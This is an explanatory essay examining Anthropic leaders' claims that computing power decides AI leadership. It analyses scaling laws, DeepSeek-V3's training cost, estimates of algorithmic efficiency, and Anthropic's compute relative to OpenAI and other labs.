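# Anthropic's leaders on whether computing power decides who leads in AI

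## What Amodei claims about scaling

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, its president, were among a small group that left OpenAI in December 2020 to start the company, which develops the Claude language models. They and their colleagues say that computing power is the most important input to advanced AI. They also say that Anthropic often had the best models with a fraction of its rivals' computing power. These claims are in tension, because if computing power decides who leads, a lab with much less of it should not be leading.

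Four of the founders (Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei) helped write the 2020 paper, produced largely at OpenAI, that is the best-known evidence for the first statement. Amodei was convinced earlier. A 2025 profile in the technology newsletter Big Technology traces his conviction to the Chinese search company Baidu, which he joined in 2014 and where he saw speech recognition improve smoothly as the models grew. The profile describes him as perhaps the purest believer in scaling among the heads of AI research, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Yann LeCun of Meta were suggesting that human-level AI would need further breakthroughs.

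Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips, that a lab uses to train and run its models. Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Then, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as maths problems and receives a reward when it succeeds. Inference means running the trained model to answer users. Pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference all use the same stock of chips, so a lab that wants a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, has to decide how to divide the chips among them.

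### The 2020 scaling law

A scaling law is a measured regularity by which performance improves predictably as compute, data and model size grow. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. For each one they recorded the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. Given enough data and a model of the right size, the loss L fell with training compute C as

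L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C₀ is a constant fitted to the data. The exponent is small, so the returns are too. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Doubling the compute cuts it by about 3%. Halving the loss would take 2^20 times the compute, roughly a millionfold increase.

Those percentages understate the effect, because loss does not measure usefulness. Big Technology describes GPT-3, the OpenAI model whose development Amodei led, as a hundredfold scale-up of GPT-2. Under the law, an increase of that size cuts loss by about a fifth, but GPT-3 could write code, summarise and translate well enough to surprise outside researchers. The equation does not predict which abilities will appear at which loss.

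The same arithmetic gives a first idea of what a compute lead is worth. A lab with a third of its rival's compute, and otherwise identical methods, ends up with a loss a little under 6% higher. On a logarithmic scale that is about a quarter of the distance from GPT-2 to GPT-3: a real handicap, but one that a good enough improvement in method could make up. (Amodei calls such improvements "compute multipliers".)

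Kaplan and colleagues found the scaling law when neither data nor model size was the bottleneck, and they noted that the trend must flatten before the loss reaches zero. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes such laws as local empirical models, whose slopes can differ between experimental settings.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised labs to spend most of any extra compute on larger models and little on more data, which turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Their 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on the same compute budget by using four times the data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes the earlier mistake to extrapolating from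 the early part of training runs. Two labs with equal compute could therefore have built models of clearly different quality in 2022, depending on whose advice they followed.

### The Big Blob of Compute

Amodei restated his view at length in February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential*. He said that he still held the hypothesis he had set down in 2017 in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". Its claim is that clever techniques matter little and a few basic inputs matter a great deal. Speaking from memory, he thought he had listed seven:

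1. the amount of raw compute
2. the quantity of data
3. the quality of the data, which must cover a broad range
4. how long the model trains
5. an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting text or reaching a rewarded goal
6. and 7. normalisation and conditioning, which keep the calculation numerically stable so that the compute flows smoothly

Only one of the seven factors on Amodei's list is raw compute. Training time overlaps with it. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens processed, so a longer run of the same model uses more. But two labs with identical data centres could still differ in data quality, the objective and the two stability items. It therefore seems odd for Amodei to say that "all the cleverness, all the techniques" matter little. The most charitable reading is that he means cleverness aimed at particular abilities,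 such as a special module for grammar or reasoning, and not skill with data, objectives and stability, which are on his list. He told Patel that supposed barriers to particular abilities have tended to disappear as models grew.

Amodei leaves most of this out of his shorter statements. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, he wrote that scaling laws predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities as computing power increases, and that more than a decade of evidence supports them. The 2020 law describes prediction loss, which is much narrower than general cognition, and it shows diminishing returns to each added unit of compute. The exponential growth is in the compute itself, and Amodei told Patel that the amount the industry builds roughly triples each year.

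### Does reinforcement learning scale the same way?

Patel objected that the old trends concerned pretraining, and that reinforcement learning had no publicly known scaling law. Amodei replied that reinforcement learning showed the same pattern, with scores rising log-linearly, so that each tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points. He said that other companies had published such curves for maths contests and that Anthropic saw them across a wide variety of tasks, but he gave no figures for Anthropic.

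A public law did exist by then, though with a different shape. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single chip) to study it in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. Performance followed an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off at a ceiling. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run closely predicted the second half.

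The middle of an S-curve looks like a straight line, which reconciles most of the evidence. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on chess and found log-linear gains before saturation. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), a product announcement, reports log-linear growth on the training tasks and smooth gains on tasks the model had not seen. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare the two shapes most directly in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of training a 14-billion-parameter model, then continued training to step 350. The straight line predicted the later scores better when the model trained on maths alone, but when they added coding problems, the gains flattened and the S-curve did better. Both shapes predicted scores on coding and planning tests less reliably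 than scores on maths tests.

So Amodei's description is accurate over a limited range. It cannot hold indefinitely on any one test, because a pass rate cannot exceed 100%. Labs can move on to harder tasks, but the record is then a series of short trends, and treating them as one long trend requires a further assumption. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) are wary of that assumption. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, they found that a skill rating rose log-linearly with compute in two video games, predictably enough to forecast a run with a hundred times more compute, but they argue against expecting such laws in arbitrary environments.

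Some of Khatri and colleagues' other results fit the Big Blob hypothesis less well. Many popular refinements changed only how fast a model approached its ceiling, as Amodei might expect, but a few changed the ceiling itself. Doing the calculation in the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from a 52% pass rate to 61%, which Amodei could count as a gain in numerical stability. Replacing a widely used loss function, the formula that training optimises, with a newer one also raised it by a large margin, and that change is much closer to the kind of technique he says hardly matters. If the fitted ceilings are right, a lab using the older function could not have caught up by buying more chips.

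Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) uses charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models to estimate how performance improves with compute. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the score on a maths contest from about 33% to 66%. A hundredfold increase in inference compute, which lets the model think for longer, raised it from about 20% to 80%. Going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take roughly 10,000 times the compute. Ord argues that labs could manage such large increases only because they started from almost nothing. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* similarly forecasts that growth in this kind of training will slow to match growth in total training compute, which was about fourfold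 a year. Ord's estimates assume that training methods stay the same, and better methods would reduce the compute needed.

### Sutton's objection

Patel's other, deeper challenge drew on Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, whom Patel had interviewed in September 2025. Sutton is an unexpected critic because Amodei regards the argument of his essay "The Bitter Lesson" as basically the same hypothesis as his own. "The Bitter Lesson" argues that general methods that exploit growing compute eventually outperform methods that build in human knowledge.

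Patel presented the objection as a paraphrase of Sutton that Sutton might not endorse. The objection is that a system with the true core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and compute, or a simulated workplace with automatic scoring, to learn how to use Excel or a web browser. People learn these things on the job. If labs have to build in such skills one at a time, they are probably missing a learning algorithm and scaling the wrong thing. Patel had already argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that either models will soon learn on the job, which makes these environments pointless, or they will not, which means human-level AI is not close. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton himself holds that an agent must keep learning from its own experience and that language models amount to about a quarter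 of intelligence.

Amodei based part of his reply on the early GPT models. GPT-1 trained on a narrow body of text, mostly fiction as he remembers it, and generalised poorly. GPT-2 trained on a broad scrape of the internet and began to do things nobody had taught it, such as continuing the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, a crude linear regression. He thinks reinforcement learning is going through the same transition as it expands from maths contests to code to many other tasks. On this view, developers use the environments to supply breadth and don't expect them to cover every skill.

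Amodei conceded that models need trillions of tokens to train and humans do not, which he called a genuine puzzle that probably does not matter. He suggested that training falls somewhere between evolution and learning, because a model starts from random numbers while a human brain starts with the results of evolution. Once trained, a model can also learn a good deal from the material it is given, up to about a million tokens at a time. He thought this might be enough even without learning on the job, and that there was a good chance of solving learning on the job within a year or two.

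The GPT-2 story is an analogy, and there is little public evidence on whether reinforcement learning follows the same pattern. When Cheng and colleagues trained two models on the same maths problems, both improved at maths, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Adding code to the training improved coding but did not bring general improvement. These results are evidence against easy generalisation, but only weak evidence against Amodei's view, since he would expect poor results from training on just one or two subjects. Meta's gains on unseen tasks give his view some support, but they do not show how much those tasks differed from the training set. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic already sees substantial generalisation from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them. He did not say how many environments would be enough, or what result would convince him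 that the approach had stalled.

He also left open what happens if the puzzle does matter. If someone found a method that learns from a thousandth of the data, much of the advantage of owning the most chips could disappear, at least until the larger labs copied the method.

### Three things "compute decides" can mean

The weakest claim is that no lab can build a frontier model without a certain minimum amount of compute. This could be true even if several labs take turns in the lead and the minimum for any given level of ability falls as methods improve.

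A stronger claim is that more compute is better, other things equal. Scaling laws measure this, and the evidence for it is good. But the qualification matters a lot. Gopher and Chinchilla were trained with the same compute, and Chinchilla performed better because it was a smaller model trained on more data.

The strongest claim is that whoever owns the most compute wins. This is true only if differences in method are too small or too short-lived to offset differences in compute, which no scaling law measures. Amodei himself gave an argument against the claim when he asked Patel whether a trillion dollars of compute a year would bring substantially more gains than 300 billion. Patel said yes, if a competitor was buying the trillion. Amodei allowed "some gain" and turned to the risk that the competitor would go bankrupt first. Elsewhere in the conversation, he cited "log returns to scale" to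 explain why a lab should not put nearly all its compute into training. But he also described a mechanism that could favour whoever is ahead. He estimated that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's work by 15 to 20%, against about 5% six months earlier, and he expected that advantage to snowball. If the speed-up depends on how many models a lab can run, a lead in compute could compound in a way that the 2020 law does not capture.

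## The argument that DeepSeek was on the expected cost curve

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, released a language model called DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and another, R1, in January 2025. V3 is an ordinary pretrained model. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further with reinforcement learning, and R1 works through problems in writing before answering. Both models came close to the best American ones on some tasks, and DeepSeek said V3 cost only about $5.6 million to train. According to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, investors worried that such cheap models could threaten the dominance of leading AI companies, including the chipmaker Nvidia. Nvidia's shares fell about 17%.

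Amodei argued the same month, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, that the cost of training a model of a given ability had been falling for years and that V3 was roughly in line with that trend. He therefore did not see the episode as a counterexample to the view that compute decides who leads, although it looked like one. He found the drop in Nvidia's shares baffling.

### Compute multipliers

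Amodei starts with a hypothetical example in which each tenfold increase in training cost raises the share of important coding tasks a model can solve by 20 percentage points. A $1 million model might solve 20%, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%.

A compute multiplier shifts this curve. With a 2x multiplier, a lab reaches 40% for $5 million instead of $10 million. Amodei says that every frontier company finds multipliers of about 1.2x regularly, about 2x sometimes, and about 10x very occasionally. On a fixed budget, these add about 1.6, 6 and 20 percentage points on his example curve.

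Six improvements of 1.2x would multiply to 3x if they were independent, but in practice they overlap. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured the gains from the main changes that separate a modern language model from an LSTM, the type of network that preceded today's Transformers. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7x, but making all the changes together gave a 7.9x improvement.

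Suppose a lab planned to spend $100 million on training and its methods become 4x more efficient. It can now have the same 60% model for $25 million, or a 72% model for the original $100 million. Amodei says companies choose the better model, because more intelligence is worth so much, and then also raise their budgets. This is why he thought cheaper training was no threat to Nvidia. Anthropic's spending fits this pattern. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, although much of that may go to serving users.

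Amodei also describes a rarer kind of change, in which the field starts scaling something new. From 2020 to 2023, labs scaled pretraining. In 2024 they began to scale reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning, which matters for R1 but not for the argument about V3.

### The eightfold calculation

Amodei compares V3 mainly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized model that Anthropic had trained 9 to 12 months before he wrote. He assumes that the cost of a given level of ability falls about 4x a year. Over 9 to 12 months that is a factor of 2.8 to 4, which he rounds to "3-4x". He allows another factor of 2 because V3 was weaker than Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a weaker model is cheaper to train at any date. Using the upper figure of 4, the combined factor is 8, so V3 would be exactly on trend if it cost an eighth as much as year-old American models.

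The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of training the model at $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 per GPU-hour. Training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, nearly all of them for pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 chip made for the Chinese market.

Eight times V3's training cost is about $45 million. Amodei says only that Sonnet cost "a few $10M's". V3 was 5.4 times cheaper if Sonnet cost $30 million, which is within the trend, and 9 times cheaper if Sonnet cost $50 million, which is slightly ahead of it. He concludes that V3 was on trend at best and probably behind it. This implies that Sonnet cost less than $45 million, but outsiders cannot check this.

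His dates also slightly favor his case. He counts 9 to 12 months back from January 2025, but DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December, and elsewhere in the essay he puts the gap at 7 to 10 months. At 4x a year, with the same allowance for quality, the expected saving is then 4.5x to 6.3x, and the dividing line falls to between $25 million and $35 million. "A few $10M's" could be on either side of that.

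The table shows the most Sonnet could have cost if V3 was no better than the trend. If Sonnet cost more, V3 beat the trend.

| Yearly fall in cost | 7 months apart, equal quality | 7 months apart, V3 weaker by 2x | 12 months apart, V3 weaker by 2x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.68x | $8M | $15M | $19M |
| 3x | $11M | $21M | $33M |
| 4x | $13M | $25M | $45M |
| 10x | $21M | $43M | $112M |

If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 is on trend in only four of the twelve cases. Whether V3 is on trend depends heavily on the allowance for quality, which is the assumption with the least support. Amodei says V3 came close on some important tasks and lagged on others, such as real-world coding, but he does not show how he turned that into a factor of 2.

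The size of DeepSeek's saving also depends on which model V3 is compared with. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse. Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours on the superior H100, 11 times as many hours as DeepSeek, and released its model only five months earlier. At a rate of 4x a year, the saving over five months would be less than 2x. V3's design explains part of the difference. Llama uses all its parameters for every token, whereas V3, a "mixture of experts", activates only 37 billion of its 671 billion. Amodei credits DeepSeek with real innovation in pushing this method further than before and in managing the key-value cache, the working memory that a model keeps of earlier tokens.

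V3 was far more efficient than the best-documented American model. If Amodei's account of Sonnet is right, Anthropic had already reached roughly similar efficiency without disclosing it.

DeepSeek's reported figure of 2.8 million GPU-hours is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to the model's size and data and gets about 2.5 million. This estimate assumes DeepSeek gave the right number of tokens, which, as Amodei notes, outsiders cannot verify.

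### How fast do training costs fall?

Amodei cites a 2020 paper from his team at OpenAI for an efficiency improvement of 1.68x a year. In that paper, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) studied image classifiers, not language models. They found that matching AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019. Efficiency therefore doubled every 16 months, or improved 1.68x a year. The total gain would have been 30x instead of 44x if AlexNet's developers had stopped training when further passes through the data no longer helped much.

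The 4x figure is Amodei's guess at the current rate. He says that progress has probably sped up since 2020 and that the older figure leaves out hardware and engineering efficiency. It is unclear how much of the difference he attributes to each.

The range of published estimates for language models includes Amodei's guess. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every 8 months, which is an efficiency gain of 2.8x a year, with a 95% interval of 1.8x to 5.3x. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a gain of about 3x a year from the falling price of running models, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that both estimates agree closely with Amodei's. This agreement supports his figure less than it seems to, because Epoch's estimate is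 for pretraining, the second is for inference, and his is a guess.

Other estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects central estimates for pretraining from 3x to 20x a year and gives a best guess of 10x for all training, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the cheapest model to reach each level of ability, which is arguably the right comparison for DeepSeek because it was catching up with abilities that others had already shown to be possible. If progress was anywhere near 60x a year, V3 was expensive for its date.

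These numbers are based on few data points, since labs rarely disclose training compute. Epoch AI gives the example of two models released a month apart, one using a fifth of the other's compute. Naively, that implies a yearly improvement by a factor of 5 to the 12th power. Some of the statistical models also assume that every lab has equally good methods at any given time. That is a serious flaw here, because the dispute over DeepSeek is about whether one lab's methods were better than another's.

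Recent attempts to measure the causes directly have produced lower estimates at small scale. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times more efficient. If these gains multiply, the total is about 44x over six years, or 1.9x a year. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models, and that the main value of new designs was to make very large training runs possible.

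Gundlach and colleagues reach the related conclusion, by extrapolation, that the move from LSTMs to Transformers and Chinchilla's corrected balance between model size and data together account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. The gains from both changes grow with compute, so some of what looks like a steady stream of new ideas may come from running a few old ideas on more chips. However, their own training runs were tiny, and Epoch AI points out that they extrapolate across five orders of magnitude.

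The newest data come from inside OpenAI. In November 2026, Pachocki (2026) published the loss of the company's base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests the mundane explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and a stock of unused compute all at once. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) relays Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, though its author doubts this.

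None of this can be converted into a yearly fall in cost. Loss falls with more compute as well as with better methods, and a lab that used a better method to train an equally good model more cheaply would show no fall in loss. Kaplan (2026) noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, when he published Anthropic's own curve, that pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning. But Amodei used an annual average to judge what one company should achieve in seven to twelve months, and if OpenAI's progress was this uneven, that average is a poor guide.

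### One training run and a whole fleet

In January 2025, people commonly compared DeepSeek's $6 million with the billions that American companies were spending. Amodei rightly objected that this compares the cost of one training run with a company's entire spending. Gregory Allen made the same point in testimony to Congress, saying that the $6 million leaves out the hundreds of experiments DeepSeek ran beforehand. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports estimates of tens of millions to several hundred million dollars for the whole V3 project.

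Amodei cited reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek owned 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, worth about $1 billion. He guessed that this was within a factor of 2 or 3 of what the major American AI companies had. That many chips could supply the 2.788 million GPU-hours used to train V3 in under two and a half days.

In earlier interviews Amodei had spoken of 50,000 H100s, but in the essay he corrects this, saying the reported total was a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s. He says the correction does not change the situation much, but he also says that H20s are less efficient for training, so the fleet was weaker than his first statement implied. How much weaker depends on the mix, which he does not give. He also wrote that DeepSeek was not substantially more short of resources than its American rivals, whereas *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive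 as saying that money had never been the problem and bans on advanced chips were.

The difference between the cost of a run and the cost of a fleet does not affect the eightfold calculation, because Amodei's figure for Sonnet is also for a single run.

### The crossover point

Amodei thought R1 was much less interesting than V3. In early 2025 every company was still spending little on reinforcement learning, and raising the amount from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. He called this a "crossover point" because, for a short time, any company with a strong pretrained model could cheaply turn it into a good reasoning model. He guessed that R1 had added very little to the cost of V3, and predicted that the opportunity would soon disappear as everyone scaled up.

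The guess about R1 was right. In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek disclosed that the training had cost $294,000, about 5% of the cost of V3. The Decoder reports that the run used 512 H800s and that DeepSeek had also used older A100 chips to prepare a smaller prototype. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) gives a similarly low cost for M1, a model from another Chinese company, MiniMax. Its reinforcement learning stage took three weeks on 512 H800s and cost $530,000.

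Amodei's low opinion of R1 as research has held up less well. A commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a copy of the essay on the forum LessWrong, asked why he had ignored R1-Zero, a companion model that the team behind the ARC-AGI benchmark considered more important than R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* describes DeepSeek's major innovation as training a model to reason by trial and error, without human-selected examples. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told the magazine that almost all work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way. OpenAI researchers reportedly suspected DeepSeek of training on their models' outputs, which would make its costs misleading. DeepSeek denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, and a reviewer of the R1 paper said replications by other labs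 suggest the method works without them.

The opportunity probably closed quickly for companies trying to match the newest models. A forum commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimated that reinforcement learning had almost reached the scale of pretraining by Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. At that scale, a company could no longer match the newest models for a few hundred thousand dollars, but labs publish too little about this stage of training to confirm the estimate. Matching R1 became easier, as Amodei had expected when he told the newsletter ChinaTalk that several companies would soon produce models of that quality very cheaply. Despite rising costs, Anthropic still described the Chinese labs as "not far behind" in May 2026, though it put them at least several months behind the American frontier.

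### Do better algorithms replace compute?

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, generalizes Amodei's argument, claiming that better algorithms depend on compute and multiply its effect but are "not a substitute for it". Finding better algorithms requires experiments that run on chips, so a lead in compute should produce a lead in algorithms.

"Not a substitute" makes more sense as a claim about competition than as a literal one, because by Amodei's own definition a 2x multiplier lets a lab get the same result with half the chips. If two labs know the same methods and both spend the savings on bigger models, the lab with more chips stays ahead. It may pull further ahead, because some methods work better at scale. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8x to 29x as the performance target rose. Epoch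 AI also quotes Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale.

The claim about discovery is harder to defend in full. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used to develop each. Half of them would have been possible under a cap of either eight H100s or the total compute used to train GPT-2. Among innovations that needed significant resources, the requirement doubled each year, which is slower than the 4.1x annual growth in training budgets that Gundlach and colleagues estimated for notable models. Labs can also adopt what others have discovered. DeepSeek published V3's methods, and Amodei expected American companies to use any that they did not already have.

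Economic modelling has not settled how far researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) fits two models to data from AI labs. In one, research labour and compute are strong substitutes. In the other, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, extra labour is of almost no use without extra compute.

Evidence from Anthropic points to something in between. In November 2026 METR estimated that the company's research had accelerated over the past year and that AI had caused 80% of the acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, infers that extra labour, much of it from AI, roughly doubled the pace without a shortage of compute. He thinks this rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks but not a bottleneck later. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's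 acceleration*, replies that Anthropic had strong reason to give its more productive researchers more chips, and that allowing for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration to below half.

Tadepalli uses an equation in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If these assumed exponents are right, a lab with a third of its rival's research compute and the same labour would progress about 61% as fast. To keep up, it would need about two and a half times its rival's labour, or researchers who were that much better at choosing experiments.

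## How Anthropic competed with less compute, and how much it then bought

Anthropic's leaders say their company has overcome a shortage of chips. Daniela Amodei told CNBC in January 2026 that Anthropic had "always had a fraction" of its competitors' compute and capital, and that its models had been "the most powerful, most performant" for "the majority of the past several years". PYMNTS's *Anthropic President Criticizes Overspending by Rivals* notes that OpenAI was then in the news for $1.4 trillion in infrastructure commitments.

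### How much less it had

The claim about capital is true of the early years. Anthropic announced funding rounds of $124 million in 2021 and $580 million in 2022. Microsoft had put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019 and reportedly agreed to invest $10 billion more in January 2023. Google could pay for its research out of profits.

TechCrunch reported in April 2023 that Anthropic had told investors it planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a much stronger model. Anthropic warned them that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. It was behind when it made this case for funding, which assumed that a lead grows over time.

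Public compute estimates begin in 2023. Most of the estimates below come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which converts different chips into equivalent numbers of Nvidia H100s.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW, about 100,000 H100s at year-end | $433 million spent on compute |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW, about 400,000 H100s at year-end | compute bill just over 40% of OpenAI's |
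| 2025 | 1.9 GW, about 1.7 million H100s at year-end | bill just over 40% of OpenAI's; about 1.4 GW and at least 1 million H100s at year-end |

Anthropic's 2025 figures seem inconsistent, since its spending for the year was small but its 1.4 GW was 74% of OpenAI's capacity. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's spending rose late in the year, which would explain the large capacity in December. The 1.4 GW figure comes from an internal OpenAI memo, and OpenAI may not know Anthropic's capacity precisely.

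Elon Musk's xAI probably had less computing power than Anthropic at the end of 2025, with the equivalent of 600,000 to 700,000 H100 chips, so "competitors" is too broad a word. Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million, but Epoch AI guesses that slightly under half served its AI lab, Google DeepMind. Meta owned 2.3 million, divided between its AI lab and the systems that choose posts and advertisements, and was still trying to catch up in May 2026. This is weak evidence against the strongest version of the claim that compute decides who leads, because nobody outside Meta knows how many of those chips its AI researchers could use.

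### Which Claude models led

Anthropic released no model to the public in 2021 or 2022. It launched Claude in March 2023, the same day OpenAI launched GPT-4, which was clearly stronger. Claude 2, released that summer, did not close the gap.

Anthropic's record improved from March 2024, when it released Claude 3 Opus. The model beat GPT-4's published scores on most of the standard tests that Anthropic reported, and it briefly ranked first in Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed in June and became a favourite of programmers. In October, an updated version solved 49% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, more than any other publicly available model. By then OpenAI's o1-preview had taken the lead in competition maths.

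That division largely persisted through 2025. Claude models were at or near the top in coding for most of the year, and Claude Opus 4.5 passed 80% on SWE-bench Verified in November. OpenAI and Google more often led in maths and on broad tests of reasoning. Daniela Amodei's claim is thus defensible for coding from mid-2024, about a year and a half before she made it, but it is an exaggeration as a statement about the best overall model over "several years".

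### What a deficit costs

On the illustrative curve in Dario Amodei's DeepSeek essay (20 points for each tenfold increase in compute), a lab with a smaller budget and the same methods loses 20 × log₁₀(d) points, where d is the factor by which its rival outspends it:

| Share of the rival's compute | Points lost | Multiplier needed to draw level |
|---|---|---|
| 74% | 3 | 1.35x |
| 50% | 6 | 2x |
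| 40% | 8 | 2.5x |
| 33% | 10 | 3x |
| 10% | 20 | 10x |

OpenAI spent about 2.5 times as much on compute as Anthropic in 2024 and 2025. Based on Amodei's account of how often labs find compute multipliers, Anthropic could make up a gap of that size. A smaller lab can therefore have the best model without contradicting the scaling laws.

But a multiplier helps only while rivals lack it. If methods improve 4x a year, as Amodei assumes, a factor of 2.5 equals about eight months of progress. Anthropic would have had to stay eight months ahead of OpenAI in its methods to match it. A smaller lead would be enough if Anthropic put more of its compute into training, or if it aimed for the top in one field and accepted second place in others.

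Total compute also did not strictly limit the size of a training run. If training Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $30 million to $50 million, which fits Amodei's description, that was about a tenth of Anthropic's compute spending in 2023. Anthropic could afford a run of that size, though a richer lab could have run more experiments and served more users.

### Explanations for the record

Better data is a plausible explanation. The 12-fold gain that Patel and Han measured in small models would more than make up for a compute deficit as large as Anthropic's, but there is no public evidence that Anthropic's data was better than OpenAI's or Google's. Better reinforcement learning and other late stages of training could also explain it, but Anthropic has not published comparisons that would show its own choices were responsible.

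Anthropic's focus on coding and business customers is a better-supported explanation. It matches the tests on which Claude did best, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes the company's "pole position" in June 2026 largely to its early focus on enterprise customers, though it warns that the lead could be fleeting. Specialising would explain how a lab with less compute came first in a valuable field without coming first everywhere.

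There is also some evidence that Anthropic runs its models efficiently. It divides its work among Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD processors. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that, in its IPO prospectus, the company said the software for doing this took "years of significant investment". The financial results are consistent with efficient use of compute. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, mostly on research and development, and less than a third of it on serving customers. Revenue was $16.3 billion, more than $5 for every dollar of compute that served customers. However, high prices would produce the same ratio as efficient software, and the two explanations can't be distinguished from these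 figures.

### How much to buy

In his February 2026 interview with Patel, Dario Amodei explained why a company that expects enormous demand might still limit how much compute it buys. A lab has to reserve data centres a year or two before it can use them, so in early 2026 he was deciding how much compute to have in 2027. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to an annual rate of roughly $10 billion. Two more years at that pace would bring it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. To meet that demand, he would have to order $1 trillion of compute a year, or $5 trillion over a five-year contract.

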